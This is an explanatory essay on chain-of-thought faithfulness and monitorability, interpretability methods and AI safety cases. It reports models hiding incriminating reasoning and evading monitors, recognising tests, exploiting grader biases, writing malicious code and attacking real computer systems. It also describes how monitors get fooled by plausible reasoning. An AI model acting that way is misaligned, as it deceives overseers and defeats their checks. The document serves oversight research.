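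Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by inserting mistakes into the text or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on those steps. Models relied heavily on the text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others, and larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks. The study predates the current generation of reasoning models.

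Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added a cue to multiple-choice questions and tested whether models would describe its influence when it affected their answers. The three reasoning models described this influence much more reliably than any of the non-reasoning models. Chua and Evans note that the tasks were artificial and that describing cues is only one aspect of faithfulness.

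Requiring an explanation to mention the cue may also be too strict a test of faithfulness. According to Exame, Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a cue can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures. This is a good defence of the models' faithfulness, but it is less reassuring for safety, because a person reading those steps still wouldn't learn about the cue.

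### Faithful reasoning can still be hard to monitor

Monitorability, a separate property, is whether a reader of the text can detect the behaviour they are looking for. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents two cases in which evidence for one of these properties didn't establish the other. In the first, models analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in one model's internal activity associated with the step of identifying a flaw. Removing the variation along that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the written step corresponds to something the model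 used.

They then asked a jury of three language models to grade the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but it graded only 42% of the main model's analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". Across three models, it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one of the incorrect analyses, a model wrote that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. All three jurors accepted this, but the copy can't overflow the memory because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same character.

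An independent human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human grades, so the task wasn't impossible. The strongest juror, GPT-5.4, is no longer the best model available, and newer models might do better. The result still shows that a monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant information.

In the second case, a monitor recognised when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A simple rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor. The monitor's success is therefore no evidence that the written reasoning helped it, let alone that the reasoning was faithful.

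Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by an earlier one, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Plausible justifications in the reasoning may have caused the difference, but OpenAI's published account doesn't explain the result or state how many records the comparison included. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems that it missed when it saw only the actions.

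*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring an AI's reasoning can fail when that reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. If so, this monitoring is weakest where it would add most to a record of the AI's actions.

### Less of the reasoning on the page

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes avoided detection in adversarial tests. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.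 In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

If a new model's chain of thought contains fewer incriminating passages, an auditor can't tell from the text alone whether the model misbehaves less or writes down less of its misbehavior. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

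A model's architecture can add to the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until no human could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, also argues that developers shouldn't make systems more capable if doing so makes them harder for people to scrutinise.

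### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal activity to work out what the network computes. Amodei describes their progress in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic, which he leads, found that most single neurons in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. A technique called a sparse autoencoder can find combinations of neurons that correspond to cleaner concepts, which researchers call features. These features are internal to the model, unlike the input features of a Shapley explanation. Anthropic found over 30 million of these internal features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

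Researchers then began to trace how features activate one another. Two papers from 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, do this with attribution graphs, which map the influences among features for a particular prompt. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a Shapley explanation could credit only words in the question. The circuit that Amodei describes runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", so it includes an intermediate step, "Texas", that is not in the prompt.

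Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to a case in which researchers already knew how the model works. They could therefore check the graph against the known mechanism, which is impossible when the mechanism is unknown. Like a Shapley chart, an attribution graph explains only a single case, the model's response to one prompt. In 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

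### Reading words the model hasn't written

A method from July 2026 searches for concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, h, which each of its layers reads and updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W converts the list into a score for every possible next token. The lens estimates how a small change in h at an earlier layer would alter the final list, at that position and later ones:

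J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(earlier layer)

The average runs over positions in 1,000 ordinary prompts. With a single prompt, the derivative would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with the use it makes of the concept in that text. The researchers then read a particular h with

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where "norm" rescales the list and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The tokens with the highest values give a rough description of h. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, though neither was in the prompt or the answer.

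In some tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being evaluated. When the researchers removed the corresponding internal representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. They also examined two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that grade models during training, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code.

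The removal experiments are stronger evidence than the words alone, because they show that changing the representation changes the behaviour. But the researchers knew what was wrong with the two misbehaving models, so they knew which words would matter. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete, so a model may be planning a trick even if the word "trick" doesn't appear.

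In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask for its reflections. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words like "honest" began to appear in the lens. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. This supports the link between the lens and the model's behaviour, but also means that training can alter what the lens shows. An auditor would need to know whether a developer had trained the model in a way that made reassuring words more likely to appear there.

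Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can try the method, but the reproduction doesn't test the safety results.

### Finding a fault that someone planted

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating a language model's internal activity into whole sentences. One language model describes a list of activations in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the list from the description alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

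Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

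The descriptions need checking because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. A sentence can contain a false detail and still help the second model recover the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in the training directly encourages faithful explanations.

Amodei describes an earlier exercise with human investigators. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

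Both exercises are better evidence for safety than an explanation that only looks convincing, because there was a correct answer to find. But the investigators knew that the model had a flaw. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether it has one, so she also needs to know how often the tool raises false alarms. Suppose the tool finds a hidden aim in 80% of the models that have one and wrongly reports one in 10% of the others. If 5% of models have a hidden aim, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one to about 1.2%, and an alarm raises it to about 30%. Either result is useful, but neither would settle whether to release a powerful system. Auditors would also have to estimate the 80% from planted flaws, which may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own.

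### How reliable interpretability can become

Amodei thinks these tools could eventually work like a brain scan that finds a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he strongly expected it to become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He worries that AI may advance too quickly for this to help. His main argument for interpretability is that behaviour can't be trusted as evidence of honesty, because a deceptive model would also act in ways that look honest.

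Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument and now rejects it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he agrees that a sophisticated model could fake good behaviour, but thinks interpretability can't meet the standard the argument sets for behavioural tests either. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. Proving that a model contains no deceptive mechanism is also very hard, because researchers may have missed one. Nanda doubts that any current approach will provide highly reliable safeguards for systems much more intelligent than people. He is less sure what would happen if AI systems did large amounts of interpretability research.

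Below Nanda's post, one commenter suggests a way to avoid the problem of proving absence. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything that might be hidden in it. Another replies that the explanations produced so far account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they describe. Because the proposal would replace the model with an explanation, the explanation would also have to be accurate enough to perform the model's tasks.

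Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use different standards. A tool that found 80% of problems would arguably meet Amodei's goal of detecting most of them. It would fall far short of high reliability, which Nanda suggests might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

He recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability. The benefit depends on whether the methods fail in the same cases. If three methods each catch 80% of problems and their failures are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of problems get past all three. If they always fail together, 20% still do. Internal analysis can therefore be worth adding even if it is no more accurate than reading the chain of thought, as long as it makes different mistakes.

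In 2025, Nanda thought that monitoring the chain of thought would probably bring quicker benefits than interpretability. A commenter objected that the models most in need of control might reason in a form that nobody could read. The later findings on Astra and Mythos don't show that this has happened, but they make the objection more pressing.

Both research groups have since become more practical. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Their motivating example is Anthropic's work altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to counter its awareness of being evaluated. With this method, auditors can suppress a model's recognition of a test even when they can't write a prompt free of clues, which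 scores for a prompt don't allow them to do. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision for the field probably dead.

In December 2026 Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. His team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and investigating incidents, such as cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems. Explanations of a single output are better suited to such investigations than to predicting future behaviour, because the investigator already knows which action needs explaining.

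### The role of explanations in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim into smaller, checkable ones. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for outside assessments to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

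Apollo will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

The fourth claim depends most on explanations. If it is true, it also strengthens the second and third, because finding no suspicious reasoning then counts as evidence that the models didn't attempt subversion. If it is false, assessors have to rely more on what the models did. Goodfire will examine the models' internals, partly to monitor training, and this could help catch reasoning that the models don't write down. None of the claims requires dividing an output among its input features.

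Li and colleagues propose that a developer making such an argument state exactly which property it claims, which material it examined, and whether each link in the argument is supported, unsupported or assumed. For the fourth claim, the links would include that the model writes down the relevant reasoning, the monitor receives it, and the monitor recognises it. OpenAI's findings on Astra cast doubt on the first link under adversarial conditions, and the British simulation casts doubt on the third.

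OpenAI's overview of Astra treats the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. This monitoring covers all external use of the model with tools. To measure alignment, OpenAI combines fixed tests, observations of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Explanations can help interpret the results of all three, for instance by showing that a model passed a test because it recognised the test.

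Amodei thinks it is too early for governments to require interpretability tests, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He would have companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. Apollo plans to publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how that limits what readers can check.
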